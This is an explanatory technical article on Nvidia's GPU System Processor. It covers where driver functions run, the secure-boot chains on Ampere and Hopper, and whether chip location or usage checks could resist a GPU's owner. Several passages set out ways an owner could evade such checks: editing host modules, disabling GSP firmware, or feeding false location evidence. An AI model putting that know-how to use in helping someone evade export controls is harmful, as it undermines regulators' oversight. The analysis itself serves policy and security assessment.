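# Nvidia's GPU System Processor: where driver code now runs, and whether checks placed there resist the GPU's owner

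## What a GPU driver does and what the GPU System Processor is

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. The largest ones now do much of the calculation behind artificial intelligence in data centers, and Nvidia is their best-known designer. A GPU cannot work alone, so it plugs into a computer, called the host, that has its own processor, memory and operating system. The host uses software called a driver to start the GPU, send it work and collect the results. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* describes a driver as the interface between application software and hardware, in principle like the driver for a mouse or a network card.

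For most of Nvidia's history, the main part of that driver ran on the host. Since the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia's GPUs have included a management processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), and much of the driver has moved onto it. Nvidia made the move largely for speed. The move also matters to anyone who wants a GPU to enforce a rule, because the person who controls a computer can change any software that runs on the host, but can change what runs inside the GPU much less easily.

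### The driver's jobs and its three layers

When the computer starts, the driver sets up the GPU from a blank state. It then sets the chip's clock speeds and power limits and adjusts them as load and temperature change. It divides the GPU's memory among programs, keeps each program out of the others' share, and sets up the queues through which programs submit work. It also reports the GPU's temperature, errors and memory use, and which chip it is. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* gives a similar list (resource management, power control, memory handling, command submission) for the core of Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs that began outside the company. A rule about how people use a GPU would most naturally apply to the submission of work or to clocks and power, while a rule about where the GPU is would apply to reporting.

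Nvidia ships its Linux driver as one package, but the parts run in three different places, as the list Nvidia published with driver 515.57 shows. Programs call the user-space driver, a set of closed libraries that run on the host outside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The best known is the library for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. Below the libraries, a kernel module runs inside the kernel and gives everything above it low-level access to the hardware. The last layer is firmware, which is software that runs on a device's own processor, in this case the GPU System Processor (GSP).

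Suppose an administrator types a command to lower a GPU's power limit. The command-line tool calls a management library in user space, which passes the request to the kernel module. On an old GPU, the module would then change the chip's settings itself, but on a current one it sends a message to the GSP, whose firmware makes the change. The reply passes back through the kernel module and the library, both of which run on the host, before the administrator sees it.

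For enforcing a rule, the important difference between the layers is how much control the owner has over each. "Owner" here means whoever has administrator rights on the host and physical possession of the GPU, whether or not they bought it.

| Layer | Example file | Where it runs | Can the owner change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-space driver | libcuda.so | Host, outside the kernel | Yes. Nvidia keeps the source closed, but the owner can patch or replace the file |
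| Kernel module | nvidia.ko | Host, inside the kernel | Yes. Nvidia publishes source code that the owner can edit and rebuild |
| Firmware | gsp.bin | GPU, on the GSP | The owner can edit the file on disk, but signature checks are meant to stop the GPU from running the result |

Replacing the kernel module doesn't require special skill at breaking into systems. Nvidia has published the source of its open kernel modules since May 2022, and it explains how to build and install them from that source. It recommends these modules on every GPU that supports them, and they are the only kind it supports for the Blackwell generation and later. To remove a check from such a module, an owner can delete the check from the source, then build and install the module by following Nvidia's instructions.

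### The GPU System Processor

The GSP is a small general-purpose processor on the same chip as the GPU's arithmetic units. It uses RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes. Nvidia had long built small control processors of its own design, called Falcon, into its chips. In 2016 it began replacing them with RISC-V processors, partly because Falcon could handle only 32-bit code. An Nvidia chipset now usually contains between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), an account of a talk by Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans. Most of these cores have narrow duties, such as running a video decoder, while the GSP manages the GPU as a whole.

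Sijstermans described the GSP as a fundamental change in how Nvidia approaches its software. Previously, the kernel driver controlled the GPU by setting individual control registers, small storage cells on the chip whose contents switch functions on and off. With a GSP, the host sends a higher-level command and the firmware translates it into register settings. The GSP can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory and display controllers, so code running there could in principle observe or block a great deal.

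Nvidia calls the core of its driver the Resource Manager (RM), and the GSP splits it in two. The host RM, also called CPU-RM or kernel RM, stays in the host's kernel, while GSP-RM, or physical RM, runs on the GSP. Nvidia explained this division when it contributed the firmware to the public collection that Linux distributions draw on, and said that Nouveau can load and use GSP-RM too (Phoronix, *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*). The firmware therefore already works with a host driver that is not Nvidia's own, so a check inside GSP-RM cannot rely on the host running trustworthy Nvidia code.

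Turing GPUs, which went on sale in 2018, contained the processor for about three years before ordinary users could see much sign of it. In 2021 Nvidia added a file named gsp.bin to its Linux driver, and Nvidia's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 470.42.01 [beta]* describes its purpose as offloading "GPU initialization and management tasks" on some GPUs. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware*, a blog post from that summer, examined the file and found 34 megabytes of 64-bit RISC-V code for Turing, for the Ampere generation that followed, and for a chip labelled only "Gnext". A program that only started the chip would hardly need that much code. The post concluded that a significant portion of the driver could now move to the GPU, though the file's size alone could not show which portion.

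Wider use came with driver 510.39.01. Nvidia's *Linux x64 (AMD64/EM64T) Display Driver 510.39.01* (2022), the download page for that beta, dates it to 11 January 2022 and lists the GSP firmware as on by default for the T4, A100, A30, A40, A16, A2 and several other data center products. Nvidia's documentation for the earlier 470 series already mentions a few products that used the GSP by default, so some press reports overstated the change a little by treating the 2022 release as the moment Nvidia switched the processor on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Driver Unlocks Performance Boosting GPU System Processor*, for example, wrote of a feature "in hiding since the Turing generation". HotHardware's *Why NVIDIA Just Quietly Unlocked A GPU Feature* noted that the supported GPUs were all Turing and Ampere data center models. It also noted that the driver could not yet combine GSP firmware with display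 or power-management features, which gaming PCs need but compute-only servers can do without.

According to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, which accompanies driver 575.64, the firmware now runs by default on all GPUs from Turing onward. Nvidia also documents a driver setting that turns the firmware off, which moves the management work back to the host, where the owner has access to it. Nvidia explains that the open kernel modules cannot run with the firmware off because they depend on the GSP. Nvidia's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, prints the firmware's version number if it is active and "N/A" if not. This is enough for an honest administrator, but because the output comes through host software, it proves nothing about a machine whose owner has reason to lie.

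Nvidia says it moved work to the GSP for speed. Nvidia's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, from the 470 series, attributes the gain to "lower latency access to GPU hardware internals". The host reaches the GPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the connection between a computer and its add-in cards, and each register read requires a round trip across that connection. A processor on the chip avoids the trip. HotHardware gives the example of command validation, in which software checks that the memory addresses in a GPU command are legitimate before the GPU acts on it.

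The gain is not uniform. Nvidia warns that GPUs start more slowly under the open modules than under its older proprietary ones with GSP firmware disabled, and that they can take longer to enter and leave power-saving states. Sijstermans also said the GSP can improve security. Its software can isolate several virtual machines on one GPU, and can give a customer a GPU that the cloud company's own management software cannot access. The latter protects a customer from the machine's operator. Enforcing a location or usage rule against the operator on behalf of an outside authority is harder.

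### Signatures, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

GSP-RM is stored as a file on the host's disk, and the host driver loads it onto the GPU during start-up. The owner can therefore edit the file, so checks placed in it can resist the owner only if the GPU detects the edit.

*FAARM* (2025), a paper on the Mali GPUs that Arm designs, describes a management processor that runs firmware from the untrusted side of the system without a cryptographic check. An attack named MOLE replaced this firmware with its own, which could copy data out of protected memory and tamper with computations. Many kinds of device have defenses against such replacement, and Nvidia uses versions of them.

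A digital signature is a value that the maker of a file computes from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not hide the file's contents, so an owner can read signed firmware, but the owner cannot produce a valid signature for an altered version.

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each piece of code runs only after its signature passes a check. It must begin with something the owner cannot rewrite, usually code in read-only memory on the chip. It must also check the same copy of the code that it runs, because a host that can swap the file between the check and the launch can bypass the check. The *FAARM* paper treats this swap as a separate attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Nvidia's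 Hopper generation, a separate processor on the GPU verifies Nvidia's signatures before GSP-RM starts.

Rollback protection prevents the chip from running firmware below a stored minimum version number. It is necessary because old signatures stay valid. Without it, if Nvidia fixed a flaw in a location check, the GPU's owner could load an earlier signed release that still had the flaw.

Attestation lets a remote server check what a GPU is running. The GPU reports its identity and firmware and signs the report with a key that the host cannot read, so the server can verify the report even though it arrives through the owner's computer. Gu and colleagues trace the signing key on Hopper to a unique identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. The report covers the code that the GPU loaded, but not whether the data that code later received was true.

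### A location rule and an unwilling owner

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for advanced AI chips to stop smuggling to China. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may fold into the annual defense bill. The industry has given two different accounts of whether location verification is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in GPU rental will have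 to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips.

"We can do this" doesn't specify whether the GPU's owner is cooperating. Getting a GPU to report its location is a modest engineering task when the customer cooperates, but ensuring a true report from an unwilling owner is harder. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that location verification is affordable and would give investigators useful leads. They also find "significant shortcomings" that they think have received too little attention.

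The threat to plan for is an owner who has moved a GPU to a country where it isn't allowed and wants its location reports to keep showing the old address. This owner has administrator rights and can replace any software on the host, from the operating system to the CUDA libraries. Gu and colleagues assume a similar adversary in their study of Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data from the company running the machine. Their adversary can read and alter the traffic between host and GPU, install other firmware versions, and unplug the GPU and plug it in elsewhere. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package to probe its wiring, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

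Two of Gu and colleagues' assumptions do not carry over to a location rule. In confidential computing, the host driver runs inside the protected virtual machine of the customer, who wants the protection, whereas under a location rule the adversary controls the driver and everything else on the host. They also leave out attacks that merely stop the service, but a regulator has to consider these because an owner can always pull the network cable. Since a missing report invites an inspection, though, a smuggler would rather the reports keep arriving and look normal but be wrong.

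The owner can bring that about in two ways. One is to change the check's code so that it returns the old address whatever it measures. If the check is in a user-space library or a kernel module, nothing on the GPU prevents this. If it is in GSP-RM, the owner has to get past the signature, secure boot and rollback protection, or find a flaw in the firmware itself.

The other way to defeat a check is to leave its code alone and falsify its inputs or outputs. For example, a data center GPU normally has no satellite receiver and reaches the network only through its host, so any evidence of its location has to arrive through equipment that the owner controls. The owner can invent that evidence, or let the firmware compute a correct answer and replace it on the way out. Signing the answer on the GPU, with a key that the host cannot read, would expose a replaced answer. It would not expose invented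 evidence, because the GPU would also sign a false result computed from that evidence.

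## Finding out which driver functions run on the GPU and which on the host

Nvidia's documentation describes the work that moved to the GSP only in general terms, as initialization and management. How the work is divided between the GSP and the host depends on the GPU's generation, the driver version, and which of two sets of kernel modules the owner has installed. Finding out where a particular function runs therefore requires combining the documentation with what an installed driver reports and the published source code.

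### Checking an installed driver

Nvidia numbers its driver branches, so R515 means every release whose version begins with 515. Each release comes with a README, and its chapter on GSP firmware explains which GPUs use the firmware by default. The answer has changed several times, so the chapter must match the release in question. In *GSP Firmware*, the chapter for driver 525.53, Nvidia lists about two dozen data center products and warns that display and power-management features do not yet work correctly with the firmware. By driver 550.78, Nvidia had removed that warning and added the L4, L40 and H100, among others, to the list. By 575.64 it had dropped the list, because every GPU from Turing onward used the firmware by default.

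On a running machine, nvidia-smi shows the firmware version. It also appears in a text file for each GPU under /proc, the directory through which the Linux kernel exposes its state. The number should match the driver's version. The open kernel modules work only with firmware and user-space libraries from the same release, according to the README in Debian's package of the modules.

The other thing to find out is which kernel modules the machine uses. Nvidia ships an open-source set and a proprietary, closed-source set. According to Nvidia's README for R595, both sets come from the same source code and use identical user-space libraries, but a machine can use only one set at a time. The Linux command modinfo prints the installed module's license, which is "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open set and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary one.

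A machine with the open modules must be running GSP-RM. With the proprietary modules, a firmware version number means the Resource Manager runs partly on the host and partly on the GSP, while "N/A" means it runs entirely on the host. An uncooperative owner could falsify any of these readings.

### Reading the published source

The source of the open kernel modules is the best evidence of where an individual function runs. GSP-RM handles the functions that the source marks as physical. To trace a function, a reader can find where a request for it enters the host driver and follow the code from there. The host either does the work itself or sends GSP-RM a remote procedure call (RPC), a message telling the firmware to do something and return the result. If the host sends an RPC, the reader can't follow the code any further, because Nvidia does not publish the firmware's source.

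The host driver receives every request first, including those the GPU ends up handling. Programs query and configure the driver through control calls, which are numbered commands such as "read the timer". In Nvidia's published code for these calls, the host driver first checks that the calling program has registered with it and that the parameters make sense. For certain special calls, it also checks that the caller has kernel privileges. Some calls always give the same kind of answer regardless of what the caller sends, so the host can cache an earlier answer and return it without passing the request on.

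An owner who edits the host driver can remove the permission checks that run there. A reply to such a call may also come from the host's memory even when it appears to describe the GPU, and this can happen on a machine that nobody has tampered with.

Gu and colleagues added tracing code to the kernel modules to find out which of the GPU's internal processors each operation reached. They couldn't do this with the closed CUDA libraries, so they loaded altered libraries in front of them and observed events indirectly. They found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel module, whereas SEC2, a security processor on the same chip, also takes requests from user-space software. A program can therefore reach GSP-RM only through the host's kernel. Gu and colleagues could not observe the firmware itself, so they inferred what it does from the traffic and compared their inferences with Nvidia's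 patents.

### Where each function runs

Work submission, the function that matters most for a usage rule, largely bypasses the GSP. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces the process. When a program asks CUDA to copy data, for example, the closed user-space driver translates the request into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer in memory. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, then writes to the "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work. A hardware unit on the GPU reads the queue entry, fetches the commands and passes them to the engines that copy or compute.

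The kernel module takes part mainly beforehand, when it sets up the queue and gives the program direct access to the doorbell. Nvidia designed it this way because each detour through the kernel takes time. Completion works similarly, with the GPU writing an agreed value to a memory address and the program waiting for that value to appear. The route that Yan and colleagues describe does not require GSP-RM to inspect the commands.

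Yan and colleagues observed this traffic by changing the open kernel module so that every write to the doorbell paused the program while they read the new commands. They also sent their own commands to the GPU's copy engines without using CUDA. An owner could do the same, so a check inside the CUDA libraries would miss any work submitted directly. A check in GSP-RM would also miss individual submissions, unless Nvidia changed the route they take. Without that change, the check would have to act through something the firmware controls, such as clock speeds.

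Memory management is divided between the host and the GPU, and most of the evidence concerns the host's part. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on GPU security, states as background that the host's kernel driver keeps each program out of the others' data and allocates the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses programs use into physical memory locations. A separate host module, nvidia-uvm.ko, manages memory that the GPU shares with the host's processor. Yan and colleagues explain that it moves data when one processor tries to use data the other holds. Such an attempt causes a fault, which software must handle before the program can continue. At least some of this handling happens on the host, since the R595 README lists a feature for choosing which of the host's processor cores run the GPU fault handlers.

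The evidence on clocks and power comes mostly from Nvidia's own statements, which are not fully consistent. In May 2022 Nvidia wrote that the open-source Nouveau driver could use the GSP firmware to gain clock and thermal management. But in the chapter for the later R525 branch, Nvidia warned that power management did not work correctly with the firmware. It did not specify which functions were affected, and the warning may have concerned sleep and other power-saving states rather than clocks. The firmware now has a role in those states too. In the R595 README, Nvidia attributes their longer delays to restoring additional GSP state.

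Display work also appears to involve both the host and the GSP. The host runs nvidia-modeset.ko, the module that sets screen resolutions and refresh rates. But in November 2026 a user reported on Nvidia's forum that the driver timed out waiting for the GSP when a monitor reconnected, and that only a reboot fixed it. Another user reported that the GSP firmware crashed on an RTX 3080 that was throttling because of heat. Individual bug reports like these are weak evidence, but they show which events make the host depend on the GSP.

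The table gives the location of each function when GSP firmware is active.

| Function | Where it runs | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Mostly the GSP, after the host loads the firmware | Nvidia's documentation; tracing by Gu and colleagues | Which steps the host still performs |
| Clocks and power | The GSP, at the host's request | Nvidia's 2022 announcement; Nvidia's R595 README | Whether the host controls any limits directly |
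| Memory management | Host kernel for page tables and shared memory | *GPUBreach*; Yan and colleagues | How much GSP-RM does |
| Display | Host kernel and the GSP | Existence of the host module; bug reports on Nvidia's forum | Where the boundary lies |
| Fault handling | Host kernel, at least in part | Nvidia's R595 README | Which faults GSP-RM handles |
| Work submission | Host user space, writing directly to GPU hardware | Yan and colleagues | GSP-RM's part in creating queues |
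| Telemetry | Requests enter through the host kernel, which answers some from its cache | Nvidia's published source | Which readings GSP-RM produces |
| Compilation | Host user space | Inference: Nvidia says the 2022 release left CUDA and other user-space software unchanged | Direct confirmation |

Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, reported in December on an independent driver that replaces Nvidia's host software and enables GPU-sharing features and direct transfers between devices, even on consumer GeForce cards. If changing the host driver is enough to unlock a feature, host software must have been enforcing at least part of the restriction.

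### From the 2022 release to the current branch

Until May 2022, Nvidia shipped only proprietary kernel modules for its main Linux driver. With the R515 release, it published their source and let users choose between the GPL and the MIT license. Both allow anyone to modify and redistribute the code, but only the GPL requires people who distribute a modified version to share its source.

The release covered only the kernel modules, and the GSP firmware stayed closed. Nvidia said it would also keep the user-space driver, including CUDA, closed and continue to distribute it as prebuilt files. Even the published repository is not entirely source code. When Nvidia contributed GSP firmware to Linux's shared collection, it explained that it had extracted the boot loaders, the small programs that help to start GSP-RM, as binary images from that repository. Phoronix reproduced the explanation.

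The open modules work only on Turing and later GPUs because they contain only the version of the driver that hands work to the GSP, as threedots.ovh explained that May in a post on Nvidia's various drivers. The published source doesn't include the host code that would manage an older GPU directly. The owner of a GT 1030, a pre-Turing card, reported on Nvidia's forum in *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver* that the open module rejected it with a message that the card lacked the required GPU System Processor.

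At first Nvidia considered the open modules ready for production only on Turing and Ampere data center GPUs. It rated support for GeForce and workstation GPUs as alpha quality, and owners had to enable it. Nvidia said it could release the modules because it had phased in the GSP over the previous year, and predicted that the modules would eventually replace the closed driver.

*NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024), a post Nvidia published in July 2024, announced that the R560 driver would install the open modules by default. According to the post, applications ran at least as fast with them as with the proprietary modules, and the open modules had gained new abilities such as confidential computing. Nvidia required the open modules for Blackwell GPUs and for Grace Hopper, a platform that pairs a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own central processor.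 It recommended them for other GPUs from Turing to Hopper but did not require them. Older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs still needed the proprietary modules.

Nvidia's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists R580 as the last branch to support those older generations, so every GPU that later branches support contains a GSP. According to the R595 README, Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs can still use the proprietary modules, while Blackwell and later generations require the open ones. The R620 branch began on 4 November 2026, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 620.70.06 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series* (2026), and by the end of that month Nvidia listed 620.73.04 as its current production release. Linuxiac's list of changes covers graphics and games, but not which GPUs can use the proprietary modules.

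With each driver release, Nvidia publishes a source snapshot taken from an internal codebase that also serves other operating systems, so outsiders can't follow individual changes. But they can compare two snapshots to see whether a function that the host used to perform has become a request to the firmware. This comparison is worth repeating for each new branch when assessing a check, since Nvidia can move functions between the host and the firmware in any driver release.

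### How much code moved

File sizes give a rough measure of how much driver code moved to the GPU. According to threedots.ovh, the precompiled core of the R515 host driver takes up 44 MB in the proprietary set of modules and 6.3 MB in the open set, which is 86 percent less. This reduction doesn't establish that 86 percent of the driver now runs on the GPU.

That conclusion overstates how much code moved. The larger file also includes firmware for other small processors on the GPU and code to support GPUs from before Turing. The open modules could drop that support without moving the code elsewhere.

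The size of the firmware file is also misleading, because most of the file is data. In driver 515.43.04 the file takes up 39 MB, which happens to be close to the 38 MB difference between the two host files. threedots.ovh printed the file's table of sections and their sizes, which lists about 9.7 MB of executable code for the Resource Manager and about 29 MB of data. Most of the code serves all the GPU generations that the file supports.

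It's more informative to compare the 9.7 MB of Resource Manager code in the firmware with the 6.3 MB core that stays on the host. By this measure, about 60 percent of the Resource Manager runs on the GPU. This figure is approximate because the GSP and the host's processor use different instruction sets, so the same source code compiles to different sizes, and because the 6.3 MB file may contain some data. Still, it supports a more modest conclusion than the 86 percent figure does, which is that the GPU and the host each run a large part of the driver.

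Display code hardly moved in that first release. threedots.ovh measured the core of the host's display module at 1.5 MB in the proprietary set and 1.8 MB in the open set. This agrees with Nvidia's statement in the R525 chapter that it would add display features to the firmware later.

The total volume of firmware has grown since then. Nvidia's contribution to Linux's shared firmware collection, which covered Turing, Ampere and Ada, came to 62 MB. That total includes the boot loaders, and part of the growth may be repeated code, because Nvidia was by then issuing separate files for different architectures instead of one shared file. Phoronix put the firmware for AMD's GPUs at 80 MB, but that covers about a decade of models.

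These sizes also make a check in GSP-RM harder to review. A flaw elsewhere in GSP-RM could let the GPU's owner interfere with the check, so a reviewer would have to understand how it interacts with millions of bytes of other code on the same processor.

### Running a GPU without the firmware

A check in GSP-RM does nothing if GSP-RM isn't running, and Nvidia documents a way for owners of many GPUs to turn GSP-RM off. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* chapter for driver 595.80 on the FreeBSD operating system still includes the option.

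The option works only with the proprietary modules. Tianxiang tried it on driver 515.43.04 and reported in *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a question on Nvidia's forum, that nvidia-smi still showed a firmware version. A reply said the open modules were the reason. With the proprietary modules, the owner of an RTX 3070 reported in another forum thread, *5070 vs. GSP firmware*, running the card without the firmware on R590 because the firmware often kept the computer from waking from sleep. Since owners can have ordinary reasons like this to turn the firmware off, a regulator could not treat every GPU without active firmware as evidence of cheating.

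| GPU generation | Kernel modules Nvidia supports | Can the owner run it without GSP firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Proprietary only, up to R580 | Yes. These GPUs have no GSP |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Proprietary or open | Yes, with the proprietary modules |
| Grace Hopper | Open only | Nvidia documents no way |
| Blackwell and later | Open only | Nvidia documents no way |

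On generations from Turing to Hopper, then, an owner can avoid a check in GSP-RM by disabling the firmware, without breaking any protection. This includes the A100 and H100 data center GPUs. The firmware's signature does not prevent this, because the owner is not trying to run altered firmware. The evidence is less complete for Hopper than for Ampere. Nvidia lists the H100 among the GPUs that use the firmware by default and names no exception when it describes the option to disable it, but the RTX 3070 owner's report concerns an Ampere gaming card. It is uncertain how well an H100 performs its usual work with the firmware disabled.

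Nvidia could stop shipping the proprietary modules in a future branch, but owners could keep using an older one. Rollback protection for GSP-RM would not stop them, because an old driver with the firmware disabled loads no version of GSP-RM for the GPU to reject. To prevent this on these generations, either the GPU would have to stay unusable until GSP-RM was running, or an outside verifier would have to require regular signed evidence that it was running. Confidential computing is a partial precedent because it works only with the open modules, so a Hopper GPU in that mode must be running GSP-RM.

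Blackwell is a better starting point for a check because it requires Nvidia's open modules, which in turn require the GSP firmware. Switching to Nouveau would not avoid the firmware, which Nouveau needs on Ada and every later generation, though not on Turing or Ampere. To avoid GSP-RM, the owner of a Blackwell GPU would have to write a driver that manages the chip directly, and Nvidia has not published the code that would show how. Even with GSP-RM running, the host could still give the check false information.

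### How open the driver is

People who follow Linux disagree about what Nvidia's release achieved. Supporters say Nvidia opened the part of its driver that most needed outside scrutiny. Kernel code has nearly unlimited power over a computer, and for years Linux users had to run Nvidia's kernel code without access to its source. Now they can inspect, fix and build it, and Linux distributors can package and sign it. Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat praised the release, although their statements appeared in Nvidia's announcement.

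Research offers more independent support for this view. Yan and colleagues list studies since 2022 that use the published code to examine how GPUs switch between programs, how cloud customers can share a GPU, and how investigators might detect malicious activity on one. Their own work also depended on the published driver, because they used its definitions to decode commands from the closed CUDA libraries.

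In *Open Source?*, a critical reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.net, cypherpunks2 (2025) argued that Nvidia had put the low-level management code into a closed file that runs on the GSP, and could then open the rest "without revealing anything new about the GPU's inner workings." threedots.ovh had made a similar point in more neutral terms in 2022, saying that with so much of the driver on the GSP, Nvidia could remove proprietary code from the host's kernel without publishing that code.

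Both sides largely agree that the host's kernel code is open and that the firmware and user-space driver are closed. But cypherpunks2 goes too far in claiming that the release revealed nothing new, because researchers have used it to reconstruct how programs submit work and which processors handle which tasks. The favorable reading is also easy to overstate, because Yan and colleagues note that most of the logic behind CUDA operations remains in the closed user-space driver, and Gu and colleagues found that most of the components involved in confidential computing are closed too.

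Nvidia's motive is harder to establish. The company shipped the GSP four years before it published any of this source, and it had speed as a separate reason for the move. So it probably didn't create the GSP just to keep code secret, although it says the GSP's rollout made releasing the source possible.

The GPU's owner can rewrite a usage or location check in the host code, whose source is public. A check in GSP-RM would be harder for the owner to change, but also harder for outsiders to inspect, because Nvidia doesn't publish the GSP-RM source. An analysis on threedots.ovh lists the firmware file's sections and identifies its instruction set, but Nvidia has stripped out the names that would help a reader identify individual functions. To confirm what a check in GSP-RM does, a regulator would therefore need access to Nvidia's source, or specialists who could reconstruct the check's behavior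 from machine code.

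## Checking that the firmware on the GPU is Nvidia's

A regulator who had reviewed GSP-RM's source would still need to know that a particular GPU was running that code and not a copy its owner had edited. Nvidia has built two versions of the secure boot that checks this. On Ampere GPUs, the host driver takes the chip through several boot stages. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver sends one message to a dedicated security processor, which starts the rest of the boot process.

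The most detailed public descriptions come from people who could not read the firmware's source code. The Linux kernel documentation for nova-core, a newer open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, bases its description of the Ampere design on public drivers and documents. Gu and colleagues traced the start-up of an H100, a Hopper GPU, through Nvidia's open kernel modules. Both accounts are better evidence of what the host sends to the chip than of what the chip does with it.

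### Secure boot on Ampere

Two control processors on an Ampere GPU, the GSP and the security engine SEC2, take part in starting GSP-RM. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three privilege levels for code on such processors. Heavy Secure code (level 3) can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature. Light Secure code (level 2) and Non-secure code (level 0) can do less. They are usually signed too, but a Heavy Secure program checks their signatures. GSP-RM, which manages the GPU, runs as Light Secure code, so it is not the most privileged program on the GPU.

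Checking begins before the host has loaded a driver. After a reset, the GSP runs a Heavy Secure program called FWSEC, which comes from the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, FWSEC verifies and loads the programs that other control processors need early on, such as the one for power management.

Once the driver is running, it has the GSP run FWSEC again, this time with a command that creates a write-protected memory region called WPR2. The region holds power management data, and only Heavy Secure code can access it. Neither the host nor GSP-RM can create such a region or write to it. An Ampere GPU can therefore keep some memory inaccessible to an owner who controls everything on the host.

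The driver next starts Booter, the Heavy Secure program that loads GSP-RM. The driver writes Booter's address in host memory to SEC2's registers, and SEC2 copies the program into its own internal memory. Code in SEC2's boot ROM, a read-only memory built into the chip, then checks the signature on that copy. If the signature is valid, Booter runs on SEC2, authenticates GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP.

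The host can't skip Booter and load GSP-RM directly, because only Heavy Secure code can start Light Secure code. This restriction also affects legitimate drivers, because SEC2 needs another Light Secure program while GSP-RM is running, and nothing running at that point has enough privilege to load it. According to the kernel documentation, the host has the GSP briefly run a Heavy Secure program that loads the one for SEC2, and then GSP-RM resumes. So the host can interrupt GSP-RM during normal operation, but Nvidia also signed the code that takes over on the GSP.

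### Secure boot on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper GPUs introduced a simpler sequence built around the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts from its own read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, whatever the host is doing. It has finished its own secure boot by the time a driver loads. On boards that also have an external security chip, the CEC, Gu and colleagues report that both the CEC and the FSP's boot ROM authenticate the FSP's firmware.

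The host driver extracts two files, GSP-RM and GSP-FMC, from the driver package and places them in ordinary host memory. GSP-FMC is a small program that loads GSP-RM. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", the first code in the sequence that isn't fixed in the chip. The kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", which fits less well because GSP-FMC is a program.

The driver then waits until a status register shows that the FSP is ready, and sends it a single message. The message contains:

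- the address of GSP-FMC in host memory
- a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key and an RSA-3K signature, all taken from the GSP-FMC file
- the position and size of a region in the GPU's memory for firmware data
- the address of a set of start-up parameters for the GSP

The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies its signature and starts it. GSP-FMC reserves GPU memory in sizes the driver has calculated, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies that copy and starts it. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver. In confidential computing mode, the driver and the GPU also agree on keys for encrypting their later messages.

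| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Code that nobody can rewrite | SEC2's boot ROM | The FSP's boot ROM |
| Program that verifies GSP-RM | Booter | GSP-FMC |
| What verifies that program | SEC2's boot ROM | The FSP |
| What the host driver does | Runs FWSEC's memory command, loads Booter, supplies GSP-RM | Supplies GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, sends one message |

The sources differ about Blackwell. The kernel documentation describes one sequence for Hopper and Blackwell and states that SEC2 has no part in it. Gu and colleagues suggest that from Blackwell onward SEC2 can also start the GSP, in much the same way as the FSP does. They tested only H100s, so their statement about Blackwell rests on their analysis of Nvidia's kernel driver. Both accounts could be right if Blackwell supports both routes, or if different Blackwell products use different ones. Anyone evaluating a check on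 a Blackwell GPU should ask Nvidia which processor starts the sequence on that product, because the security of every later step depends on that processor's read-only code and approved keys.

### Why an untrusted host can deliver the files

In both designs, the firmware passes through memory that the owner controls. It is protected by its signature and by the order in which the GPU copies and checks the file.

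To sign a file, Nvidia computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It encodes the hash as a number *m* and calculates the signature *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*, where *n* is a public number (3,072 bits long in RSA-3K) and *d* is a secret exponent. The GPU calculates *s*^*e* mod *n*, using a public exponent *e*, and accepts the file if the result equals the *m* for its copy of the file. An owner who edits the firmware changes *m* and cannot compute a matching signature without *d*.

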